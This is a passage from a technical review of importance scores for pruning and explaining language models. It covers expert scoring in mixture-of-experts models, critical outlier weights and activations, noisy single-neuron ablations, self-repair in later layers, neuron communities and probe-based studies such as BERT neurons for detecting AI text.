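Even with the best of these importance scores, the apparent damage from pruning depends on the test. After Llama-3.2-1B lost 40% of its neurons by peak-to-peak magnitude, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 31.1% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score for following instructions rose from 10.4% to 15.2%. The same pruning lowered that score from 36.4% to 14.6% in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, so the rise doesn't show that the removed neurons had been interfering with the task. They were important in the trained version but of little use in the original, which could barely follow instructions.

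### Scores for whole experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts per token but must keep all of them in memory, so engineers often remove whole experts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, derive a family of scores for this from the damage that removing one expert does to a layer's output. For each token, the router picks a few experts and gives each a gate weight g, and the gate weights add up to 1. If f is an expert's output, the output of the layer is the sum of g × f over the chosen experts. When expert j is gone, the router replaces it with the next-best expert and recalculates the gate weights, so

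change in output = g(j) × f(j) + effect of rerouting

Computing the second term requires simulating the removal of each expert separately. Liu and colleagues drop this term and add up the size of the first term over all tokens that expert j receives. In four models, the shortcut and the exact calculation usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to remove, and always on at least roughly 85%.

The shortcut combines how often the router chooses an expert, how large its gate weight is and how strong its output is. Liu and colleagues turn these three factors into a general formula:

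score = (1 / Nᵇ) × Σ gᵅ × ‖f‖ᵝ

The sum runs over the N tokens that the expert receives. With b = 0, a frequently used expert scores higher because its sum has more terms. With b = 1, the score is an average over the expert's own tokens, so it doesn't depend on how often the expert is used. The exponents α and β, each 0, 1 or 2, control how strongly the gate weight and the output affect the score. Several published scores are special cases of this formula. If all three settings are 0, the score is N. This is the counterpart of APoZ, which also depends only on how often a unit is active.

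Qwen3-30B performed very differently with b = 0 and b = 1. Liu and colleagues scored its experts on general web text, removed the lowest-scoring 25% in each layer and tested the model without retraining. The table gives results in percent, except for writing, which another language model graded out of 100.

| Score (b, α, β) | Programming | Writing | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Multiple choice |
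|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 87.1 | 64.4 | 92.3 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
| Frequency (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 63.2 | 90.4 | 19.6 | 73.2 |
| Total output norm (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 62.3 | 91.0 | 19.4 | 73.5 |
| Mean gated output norm, REAP (1, 1, 1) | 59.9 | 60.0 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 72.1 |
| Mean output norm (1, 0, 1) | 86.8 | 57.0 | 93.7 | 79.2 | 72.7 |

Removing the least-used experts left writing, school mathematics and multiple choice almost intact but destroyed the model's ability to program. Web text contains little code, so experts that matter for code receive few tokens and rank low. Filter B, which detected a rare class, had the same problem. Averaging over only the tokens each expert receives solved it here, but made writing somewhat worse.

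Changing the scoring text can also solve this problem. When Liu and colleagues scored the experts on programming text instead, the model kept between 85.1% and 87.1% accuracy on programming under all nine scores they tried, including frequency. They recommend leaving out frequency and gate weights when the pruned model has to handle many tasks, and keeping them when it is needed for one task and the scoring text matches that task.

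A model may still need the experts that a good score selects for removal. Removing 25% of the experts from OLMoE, a smaller model, lowered programming accuracy from 34.1% to below 1% under every score based on web text. Liu and colleagues compare the scores only with each other, so the results do not show how much better any of them is than random choice.

Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) object in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that such scores treat each expert in isolation, although experts always work in groups. Suppose four experts, P, Q, R and S, each contribute an output of size 1 on one token. P and Q are active on the same token, and R and S on two different ones. All four get the same score when scored individually. But removing P and Q can change one token's output by 2, a squared error of 4, while removing R and S changes two tokens' outputs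 by 1 each, a total squared error of 2.

To take this into account, Tseng and colleagues choose the set of experts that minimises

average over tokens of ( Σ g × ‖f‖ )²

where the sum covers the removed experts that the token would have used. Expanding the square gives one term for each expert and a cross term for each pair active on the same token. Without the cross terms, the method removes essentially the same experts as REAP, the third score in the table. In one model the cross terms were on average a third as large as the single-expert terms, so ignoring them discards a good deal.

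Tseng and colleagues compared their method with four single-expert scores on three models with up to 122 billion parameters, again without retraining or a random baseline. Over 54 combinations of model, scoring text, test and pruning level, their method's average rank was 2.07 out of 5. With 40% or 50% of the experts removed, its average rank improved to 1.58, against 2.42 for REAP, and it beat REAP in every test on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, by 2.8 points on average. Its advantage grew with heavier pruning, which would be expected if the advantage comes from interactions between experts, since removing more experts breaks up more pairs.

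The method still misses important redundancy between experts that are never active on the same token. If two experts are copies of each other and the router picks one or the other for each token, their cross term is zero. By this method, removing both looks no worse than removing two unrelated experts, although either copy could have replaced the other if only one had been removed. Filters C and D were redundant in the same way. The formula also uses only the sizes of the outputs, not their directions, so it cannot detect when two experts' outputs partly cancel.

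### Outliers

Extremely large activations or weights can identify parts that a language model cannot work without. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times as large as typical ones. Setting only these to zero, without retraining, makes the model useless.

But these activations have nearly the same value for every input, and when Sun and colleagues set them to their average instead of zero, the model worked almost as well as before. The model therefore depends on a large constant in those positions, which carry very little information. Filter A was similar in the version of the four-filter network where ablating it did damage only when it was set to zero.

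A single weight can be just as critical. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one weight from a feed-forward network in an early layer, again without retraining. Perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other large weights did little harm, so size alone does not identify the critical weight. It differs from the others because it produces one of the enormous activations.

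Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for critical units in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked its units by size of activation alone and switched them off from the top down, without retraining. Switching off five feed-forward neurons was enough to raise perplexity on pictures of dogs from 2.2 to about 8,800, and the model produced no text. Switching off four outputs of the feed-forward networks, instead of neurons inside them, was also enough to make the model collapse. The same units were critical for all ten kinds of object tested, and the model also collapsed when given text without an image.

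As a control, they repeatedly switched off the same number of randomly chosen units from outside the critical set, with negligible effect. This confirms that the collapse is specific to the top-ranked units, but the test is easy to pass. The language part of LLaVA has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, and switching off five at random would be unlikely to matter under almost any theory of how the model works. Switching off the five next most active neurons would have been a harder test. On pictures of cars, the descriptions got steadily worse over the first four neurons while perplexity stayed about the same, and the model collapsed only when the fifth was switched off, so the collapse was not a simple sum of separate losses.

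A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 units, depending on the object and the type of unit. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust, but they ranked its units by activation times gradient, which is essentially the Taylor score, rather than by activation alone. The Taylor score can rank a unit low when its activation is huge but almost constant, because the loss may be nearly flat around that value even if setting the activation to zero would raise the loss sharply. InstructBLIP may therefore also have a few critical units that this ranking placed low.

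The four critical outputs in LLaVA lie in the second layer and the second-to-last layer. This fits the usual pattern of massive activations, which appear in an early layer, persist through the middle of the model and disappear near the end. If these units produce and remove massive activations, replacing each unit's output with its average should leave the model working.

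## Reasoning models in which single neurons cannot be ranked

Ranking units by removal loss only works if each removal does enough damage to measure, which may not be true in a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026), the effects of removing single neurons were smaller than the measurement error, so the ranking of neurons was mostly noise. Mishra could rank attention heads and groups of about 100 neurons.

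The study covers four models that write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek trained two of them, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. The other two are Qwen's own instruction-following models of the same sizes. The test problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions.

To score a head, Mishra ran the model on 128 solutions it had got right, replaced the head's output with its average over those solutions (mean ablation), and recorded how much the loss rose. Mishra also ablated feed-forward neurons in groups of different sizes, starting with single neurons, and measured the loss on the reasoning text.

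### Agreement between two halves of the data

A ranking that reflects the model should come out much the same on any fair sample of text. Split-half reliability tests this. One divides the sample into two halves, ranks the units separately on each, and computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Mishra reports these results for neurons:

| Neurons per group | Correlation between halves | Estimate for full samples |
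|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.366 | |
| 30 | 0.367 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.88 |

Scores from half a sample are noisier than scores from a whole one, so the last column corrects for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the formula to language models' answers for the same reason. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) points out that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. It also has no sensible meaning when the correlation is negative. There is no reason for two halves of the same kind of text to produce opposite rankings, so the −0.366 mainly suggests that these correlations are imprecise.

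The median effect of a single neuron on the loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The measurement floor, below which an effect cannot be distinguished from rounding error, was 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about four times as large. Mishra estimated this floor by making a sham change about the size of a rounding error and recording how much the loss moved. Larger groups of neurons have larger effects, but the rounding error stays the same. If neurons' effects varied independently and added up, the totals for groups of 100 would vary ten times as much as the effects of single neurons.

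Mishra's conclusion that the importance of single neurons is ill-posed, however it is estimated, seems too strong, because the floor depends partly on the number format. The models ran in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and a more precise format should lower the floor. But differences between the two samples of text would remain and could still scramble the ranking.

Noise in removal loss also limits how well any importance score can agree with it. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, estimate this limit as the square root of the product of the score's reliability and the removal loss's reliability. Even a perfectly reproducible score that was always right about single neurons would have an expected correlation of about √0.059, or 0.24, with Mishra's ranking from one half of the data, so a low correlation with such a ranking is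 poor evidence against a score.

But high reliability doesn't make a score right. Basavaraj and Kumar removed one component of each attention head's output in three small language models. The split-half reliability of the resulting damage was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. A statistic of the heads' activations that might predict the damage had a reliability above 0.99 in all three models, but its correlation with the damage was 0.46 in GPT-2 and −0.03 in Pythia-410M. Similarly, a weight norm comes out the same every time, but that doesn't show whether the network needs the unit.

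### Group effects and the sum of single effects

Mishra also ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons each and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would predict a lower loss, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. The group effect was typically only about a tenth as large as the sum.

Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. But if positive and negative effects simply cancelled, the group effect would equal the signed sum of the individual effects. A mismatch must come from either interactions between neurons or measurement errors.

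*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of changing several components together is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. Suppose removing any one of three neurons changes the loss by −1, each pair has an interaction of +2, and the three-way interaction is zero. Removing two neurons then changes the loss by −1 − 1 + 2 = 0, and removing all three changes it by −3 + (3 × 2) = +3. Each neuron looks harmful when removed alone, but the network does worse without all three.

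In a large group, tiny interactions between neurons can outweigh their individual effects because there are far more pairs than neurons: 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. If each neuron has an effect of −2 × 10⁻⁵, the sum is −0.0020. An interaction of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per pair adds 0.0022, which makes the group effect about +0.0002. Mishra found this pattern, a positive group effect about a tenth the size of the negative sum. Nobody could detect these interactions by testing one pair at a time, since each is more than 200 times smaller than the measurement floor.

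A constant measurement error could produce the same pattern. If every measurement were too low by 2 × 10⁻⁵, the sum of 100 single effects would include that error 100 times and the group effect only once. Random errors would not do this, because they would make some of the 50 sums positive. Mishra's method for scoring neurons, attribution patching, could also introduce error. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, so it ignores curvature, as the Taylor score does. Its rank correlation with real ablation was 0.65, which failed Mishra's own validation test. The sign disagreement is therefore good evidence that these single-neuron scores cannot be added up, but weaker evidence that the neurons interact.

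Interactions between attention heads are easier to establish because the effects are larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the name-completion task that Li and Janson also used. They replaced heads' outputs with the outputs from sentences containing other names. Replacing only the 26 heads in the task's known circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name more than replacing all 144 heads did.

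### Neurons and heads with large effects

Some neurons can have large effects even when the median effect is below the floor. When Mishra ablated the 1% of neurons with the highest importance scores, the loss on reasoning text rose by 0.70. Ablating random groups raised it by no more than 0.085, even when they contained 10% of the neurons. The scores can therefore identify a set of neurons that the model depends on, although they can't rank most individual neurons. This fits the results of Aguilar and of Siam and colleagues, who found that their scores beat random choice when they removed large numbers of neurons at once.

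The effects of selected neurons can also add up. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen3-0.6B with large effects on multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and zeroed all 4,096 subsets of them, using a more precise number format than bfloat16. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the subsets' effects almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The ranking of subsets was also nearly the same on rephrased questions, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00.

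This ranking is very reproducible, but it still needs careful interpretation. Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Like filter A in the four-filter network, they supplied a nearly constant value. In a second experiment, on questions that require two facts, Yavuz replaced activations with those from a related question instead of with zero. The effect of a subset was typically about 20% smaller than the sum of its members' effects.

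Attention heads were easier to rank than neurons mainly because each head is a much larger part of the model. The smaller DeepSeek model has 336 heads and 250,880 feed-forward neurons, or about 750 neurons per head. Each head outputs 128 numbers that feed into the residual stream, while each neuron outputs one. When Mishra scored heads on shuffled reasoning text as one control, the split-half correlation was 0.983.

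In a preliminary test, ablating a single head lowered the smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, while ablating each of three random heads from early layers changed it by less than 5 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test, partly because ablating one of the three random heads in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lowered accuracy by 45 points.

### Answer tokens and reasoning tokens

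A head's removal loss depends on which tokens the loss is measured on. The reasoning usually states the final answer already, so the model only has to repeat it when it answers. In all four models, the loss on answer tokens was below 0.004, a typical probability of more than 99.6% for each correct token. Removing the reasoning from the context raised this loss by 1.24 to 1.65.

The loss was so low to begin with that most ablations barely changed it. In the smaller DeepSeek model, a single head accounted for 97% of the total importance, and the ranking of the other 335 was nearly arbitrary. The sensitivity score has the same weakness on images that a network already classifies well.

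Mishra pruned each model by its answer-token ranking and by its reasoning-token ranking, without retraining. Mishra chose the number of heads to remove so that pruning by reasoning tokens cut accuracy to about half. Each run used a new sample of solutions for scoring.

| Model | Heads removed | Extra accuracy lost by scoring answer tokens | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
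| Qwen, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen, 7B | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

For the two smaller models, the performance loss was large and appeared in all five runs. The results for the larger models are inconclusive. The three runs on the larger DeepSeek model gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, so the true effect could be substantial in either direction, even though the average was −1.1.

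The near-zero loss can't fully explain the damage. Mishra also scored heads on the answer tokens with the reasoning removed, where the loss is far from zero. Pruning the two smaller models by that ranking did just as much damage, 27.6 and 35.9 points more than pruning by reasoning tokens. The damage more likely occurs because a pruned model has to write the reasoning itself. Neither way of scoring heads on answers tests that ability, because one supplies correct reasoning and the other skips it. A head that the model doesn't need for stating an answer can get a low score and still be essential for working the answer out.

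Pruning heads using a score based on the size of their weights left the smaller DeepSeek model with 1.2% accuracy after 40 heads were removed. All four models had accuracy at or near zero at the pruning levels in the table. Mishra did not prune random heads for comparison, so we can't tell whether weight magnitude did worse than chance or whether the reasoning-token ranking did much better than chance.

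Even with the reasoning-token ranking, the smaller models lost half their accuracy when pruning removed about an eighth of their heads. Those heads had the lowest scores, but the models evidently needed many of them. In the two larger models, pruning by reasoning tokens also left a slightly higher loss on reasoning text than pruning by answer tokens did, although the reasoning-token ranking was based on that loss. With three runs this may be noise, but interactions between heads could also cause it, since the scores came from ablating one head at a time.

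### Self-repair in later layers

Even a precise measurement of removal loss can understate what a unit does. When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later layers often make up for some of the loss. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass (one run of the model on one input), without the weight changes involved in recovery through retraining. Any removal loss measured in a language model is therefore the loss that remains after self-repair.

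In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate when an attention layer's output is replaced. They ran 1,209 factual prompts through a language model with 7 billion parameters and measured the logit of the predicted token, which is its score before conversion to a probability. For each attention layer, they compared how much its output directly adds to this logit with how far the logit falls when they replaced that output and let later layers respond. In the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Other attention layers contributed more than before, and feed-forward networks that normally lower the predicted token's logit lowered it less.

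Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs when only one head is removed, on ordinary text and in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

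Part of this repair comes from rescaling. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks enough to scale the rest up by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

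They think that partial repair will seldom change which heads look important, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. But repair can be nearly complete. In GPT-2's name-completion task, three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

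Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head of this kind can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal loss in the intact model as a useless head. They instead measured how much each head's effect grew after the three main heads were removed. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Measuring again after a removal also revealed the redundancy of filters C and D.

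Other recent work suggests that some self-repair comes from units that already oppose a signal in the intact model, rather than from a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened the signal from the neurons that four language models rely on to judge statements true or false. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Those 52 were already doing so before the ablation, so removing the signal also removed their opposition. This evidence comes mainly from one task, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar pattern without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written.

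The meaning of a low removal loss depends on which of these mechanisms causes it. If a neuron adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 of that, the first neuron's net contribution is 0.3, and removal loss measures it correctly. If a backup takes over when a unit is removed, that unit performed the function in the intact model, and its removal loss stays low only while the backup is present. Pruning 40 heads at once, based on scores from removing one at a time, can delete both a head and its backup.

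## Scores used to explain which neurons produce a behaviour

Researchers also use importance scores to explain a model without pruning it. They rank its neurons by importance for one behaviour, such as choosing a word that starts with a vowel after "an", and present the top-ranked neurons as the ones that produce it. Many of these scores multiply activation by gradient, as the Taylor score does, but researchers often compute them for one input at a time. Nobody retrains the model, so the chosen neurons have to account for what it does now, whether or not retraining could make up for their removal.

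### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without them. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives with only those neurons, which usually means removing all the other neurons in certain layers and leaving the rest of the model intact. It is specific if removing it does not damage other behaviours.

In the four-filter network, filter B passes all three tests for recognising otters. Filter C is sufficient for recognising dogs but not necessary, because its copy D can replace it. Together, C and D are necessary, sufficient and specific for recognising dogs. A whole network is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so an explanation must also be small or specific to be informative.

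### Gradient-based and activation-only scores

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B, without choosing any behaviour in advance. For each of ten million text prompts, they gave every feed-forward neuron the score

score = | activation × gradient of log p |

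where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then divided the linked neurons into groups, which the paper calls communities.

They tested the communities on new prompts by zero ablation, using KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved. If the intact model is certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability falls to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it falls to 82%. A community counts as explaining part of a prediction if it meets three conditions in at least one layer:

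- Removing the community changes the output by at least 0.7.
- Removing all the neurons in the layer changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all of them except the community changes it by at most 0.2.

Without the middle condition, any community would look sufficient in a layer that the prediction doesn't use. The last two removals leave in place a few "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than 20% of prompts. With communities of up to 128 neurons, 10.3% of prompts had an explanation of this kind.

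In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues used eight scores to build communities from one million prompts and tested all the communities on the same 852,263 prompts.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the most likely next token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the actual next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the margin between the two most likely tokens | 8.74% |
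| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities (random baseline) | 2.91% |
| Activation × norm of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

The random baseline beat all three activation-only scores. It led the best of them by only 0.17 points, but that is about 1,450 prompts, too many to attribute to the choice of prompts. A different shuffle might still have given a slightly different figure.

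Groups built from activation alone explain no more predictions than random groupings of neurons with high gradient-based scores. To make this baseline, Shilov and colleagues took the successful communities from the top score in the table, which is gradient-based, and shuffled their neurons between communities within each layer, so only the grouping is random. Completely random neurons would probably do much worse, so the result doesn't mean that activation picks neurons worse than chance does.

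Multiplying activation by the norm of the outgoing weights hardly helped, although Aguilar's successful pruning score uses nearly the same quantity. Since rescaling a neuron doesn't change this product, arbitrary scaling can't be the main reason that activation-only scores did badly. A more likely reason is that a neuron can add a lot to the residual stream without affecting the next token. The typical size of a neuron's contribution may be a useful guide when a pruned model has to handle all kinds of text, but explaining one prediction requires knowing which contributions affect it, and the gradient provides that information.

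The gradient-based score also found neurons that researchers had identified by other means. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in the same model to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in one layer. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores on addition prompts included 17 of those 28, whereas 40 random neurons would probably include none.

### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model predict words that start with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the output by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed it very little. Keeping only 10 of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the original six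 plus four that are always on, changed it by 0.053.

The community also seems specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which its full version passed the tests end in "an". However, the researchers tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons had a top-five score, so this figure doesn't cover any effects the community may have on other prompts.

None of the six neurons is necessary on its own. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts, after removing the other neurons in those layers except the always-on ones.

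| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the behaviour when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group makes no visible difference. This is the same kind of redundancy as between filters C and D, but in a real model. The gradient-based score still found all six neurons, perhaps because each one only had to rank in the top five of its own layer. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

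On the 8,000 prompts, removing the six neurons did more damage than removing all the neurons in their layers except the always-on ones. The larger removal changed the output by only 3.15. A possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the other neurons push the model towards words that fit the meaning whatever their first letter, such as "crucial", and nothing opposes them once the six are gone.

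### Neuron circuits for whole tasks

Li and Subramani applied similar tests to six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 10% of neurons by score on each of 1,000 examples, then kept the neurons selected on at least half of the examples. They did this with two scores, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply a form of gradient by the difference in a neuron's activation between the original input and an altered one. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, while RelP uses modified rules to compute it.

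Besides necessity, which they measure against a random set of the same size, they report a specificity gap:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits

They ran everything with both zero ablation and mean ablation. The table gives averages for neuron circuits.

| Measure | Score | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
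|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Necessity | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The neuron circuits were therefore necessary and much more specific than circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, whose gaps under zero ablation were 0.7 and 5.4 points. This conclusion holds under both ablation methods. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP, so the methods mostly agree on individual cases. The gaps may be larger under mean ablation because the averages came from altered inputs of the task under test. Ablating a neuron from another task's circuit then sets it to a value that is normal for the tested task, which should do less harm than setting it to zero.

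The circuits in Gemma-2-2B were only partly specific to their tasks. Removing the addition circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition, and three multiple-choice tasks each lost 55% to 72% of their accuracy when their own circuits were removed. But these four tasks still lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's circuit was removed.

The neurons in the task circuit also typically made up only about 4% of the neurons that the scores ranked highest for any one example. On the name-completion task, removing the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma-2-2B using learned features instead of single neurons. Removing the features shared by most sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own top features made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. The important features apparently differ from sentence to sentence,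 and averaging over the task hides them.

Very different circuits can also pass the same necessity test. The circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.16 (shared neurons divided by neurons in either circuit) but were about equally necessary. Someone who had tried only one score could easily have mistaken its circuit for the set of neurons that performs the task.

### Encoded information and used information

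Some explanations rank neurons with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the model's activations. The neurons that contribute most to the probe's predictions rank highest. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) criticises the common practice of judging such a ranking with the same probe that produced it, because doing so confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A good probe may be able to predict the property even from badly chosen neurons.

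They also show that neurons can encode information the model doesn't use. Suppose the four-filter network had a fifth filter that outputs 2 on every dog and 0 on everything else, but the next layer gives its output a weight of zero. A probe could detect dogs perfectly from this filter alone. The filter would have the same mean activation, APoZ and entropy as C and D, but removing it would not change the network's output, whether or not C and D were still there.

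### Removing and replacing values in BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used probes to detect text written by AI. BERT represents a text with 768 numbers in each of its 12 layers, and they treated all 9,216 numbers as neurons. One probe, trained with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, selected between 53 and 92 neurons. A second probe, which used all 9,216, classified the texts with 90.5% to 98.8% accuracy, depending on which of six AI models had written the AI texts.

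They then changed the selected neurons, either by mean ablation or by activation patching. Patching replaced the neurons' values for a human text with those from an AI text of the same kind (for example, two news articles). The table compares the selected neurons with random sets of the same size.

| AI model | Accuracy lost by ablating selected neurons | Accuracy lost by ablating random neurons | Human texts reclassified as AI after patching selected neurons | Human texts reclassified as AI after patching random neurons |
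|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 points | 0.01 points | 1.23% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 points | 0.00 points | 3.13% | 0.32% |
| MPT | 0.05 points | 0.00 points | 1.52% | 0.14% |
| Mistral | 0.10 points | 0.00 points | 1.73% | 0.12% |
| LLaMA | 0.11 points | 0.02 points | 1.07% | 0.11% |
| Cohere | 1.06 points | 0.06 points | 8.15% | 0.79% |

For every AI model except Cohere's, ablating the selected neurons did no more damage than ablating random ones, within the variation between runs. But patching the selected neurons changed 10 to 16 times as many predictions as patching random ones. When activations from human texts were patched into AI texts, the selected neurons changed 7 to 12 times as many predictions as random ones.

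Both results can hold because the probe adds up 9,216 weighted values and labels a text "AI" if the total is positive. Each value is standardised to have an average of zero, so mean ablation removes the selected neurons' terms from the sum. Patching replaces those terms with ones from a text of the opposite class, which typically moves the total about twice as far. Both methods leave more than 9,000 other terms unchanged, which is usually enough to keep the label the same.

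In one of the study's examples, the probe gave a human news article a 0.7% probability of being AI text. After Blicharz and Grunwald patched in 62 values from an article written by Cohere's model, the probability rose to 65.4%. The probe's total, which is the logarithm of the odds, rose by 5.59, from −4.95 to +0.64. If the average values lay halfway between those of the two articles, mean ablation would raise the total by only about 2.80, to −2.16. The probability would then be about 10%, and the probe would still classify the article as human. This article was unusual, since the same round of patching changed the classification of only 47 of 750 human texts.

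The high ratios therefore show that the selected neurons influence the probe more than random ones do, but not that the probe needs them. The greater influence is not surprising, because a similar probe selected these neurons from the same training texts. A probe trained only on the most consistently selected neurons was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time, which is better evidence that those neurons contain most of the information.

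Neither intervention tests which information BERT itself uses. Blicharz and Grunwald edited stored activations after BERT had finished processing the text, so a change in layer 3 never reached layer 4. BERT also had not learned to detect AI text; only the probe performs that task. The experiments therefore concern information that BERT encodes, and Antverg and Belinkov's distinction between encoded and used information applies to them.

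### Surviving every combination of removals

A necessity or sufficiency test usually involves just one removal. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a stricter standard. A set of components is unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same whichever combination of them one removes, wholly or partly. This means that every set that includes all the important components must be sufficient.

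Removing all the supposedly unimportant components at once is a weaker test because it can miss components that cancel each other. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both count as unimportant under the weaker test, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, which makes both important under the stricter definition. The sufficiency test of Shilov and colleagues removes nearly all the other neurons in the chosen layers together, so it would not detect such pairs among them.

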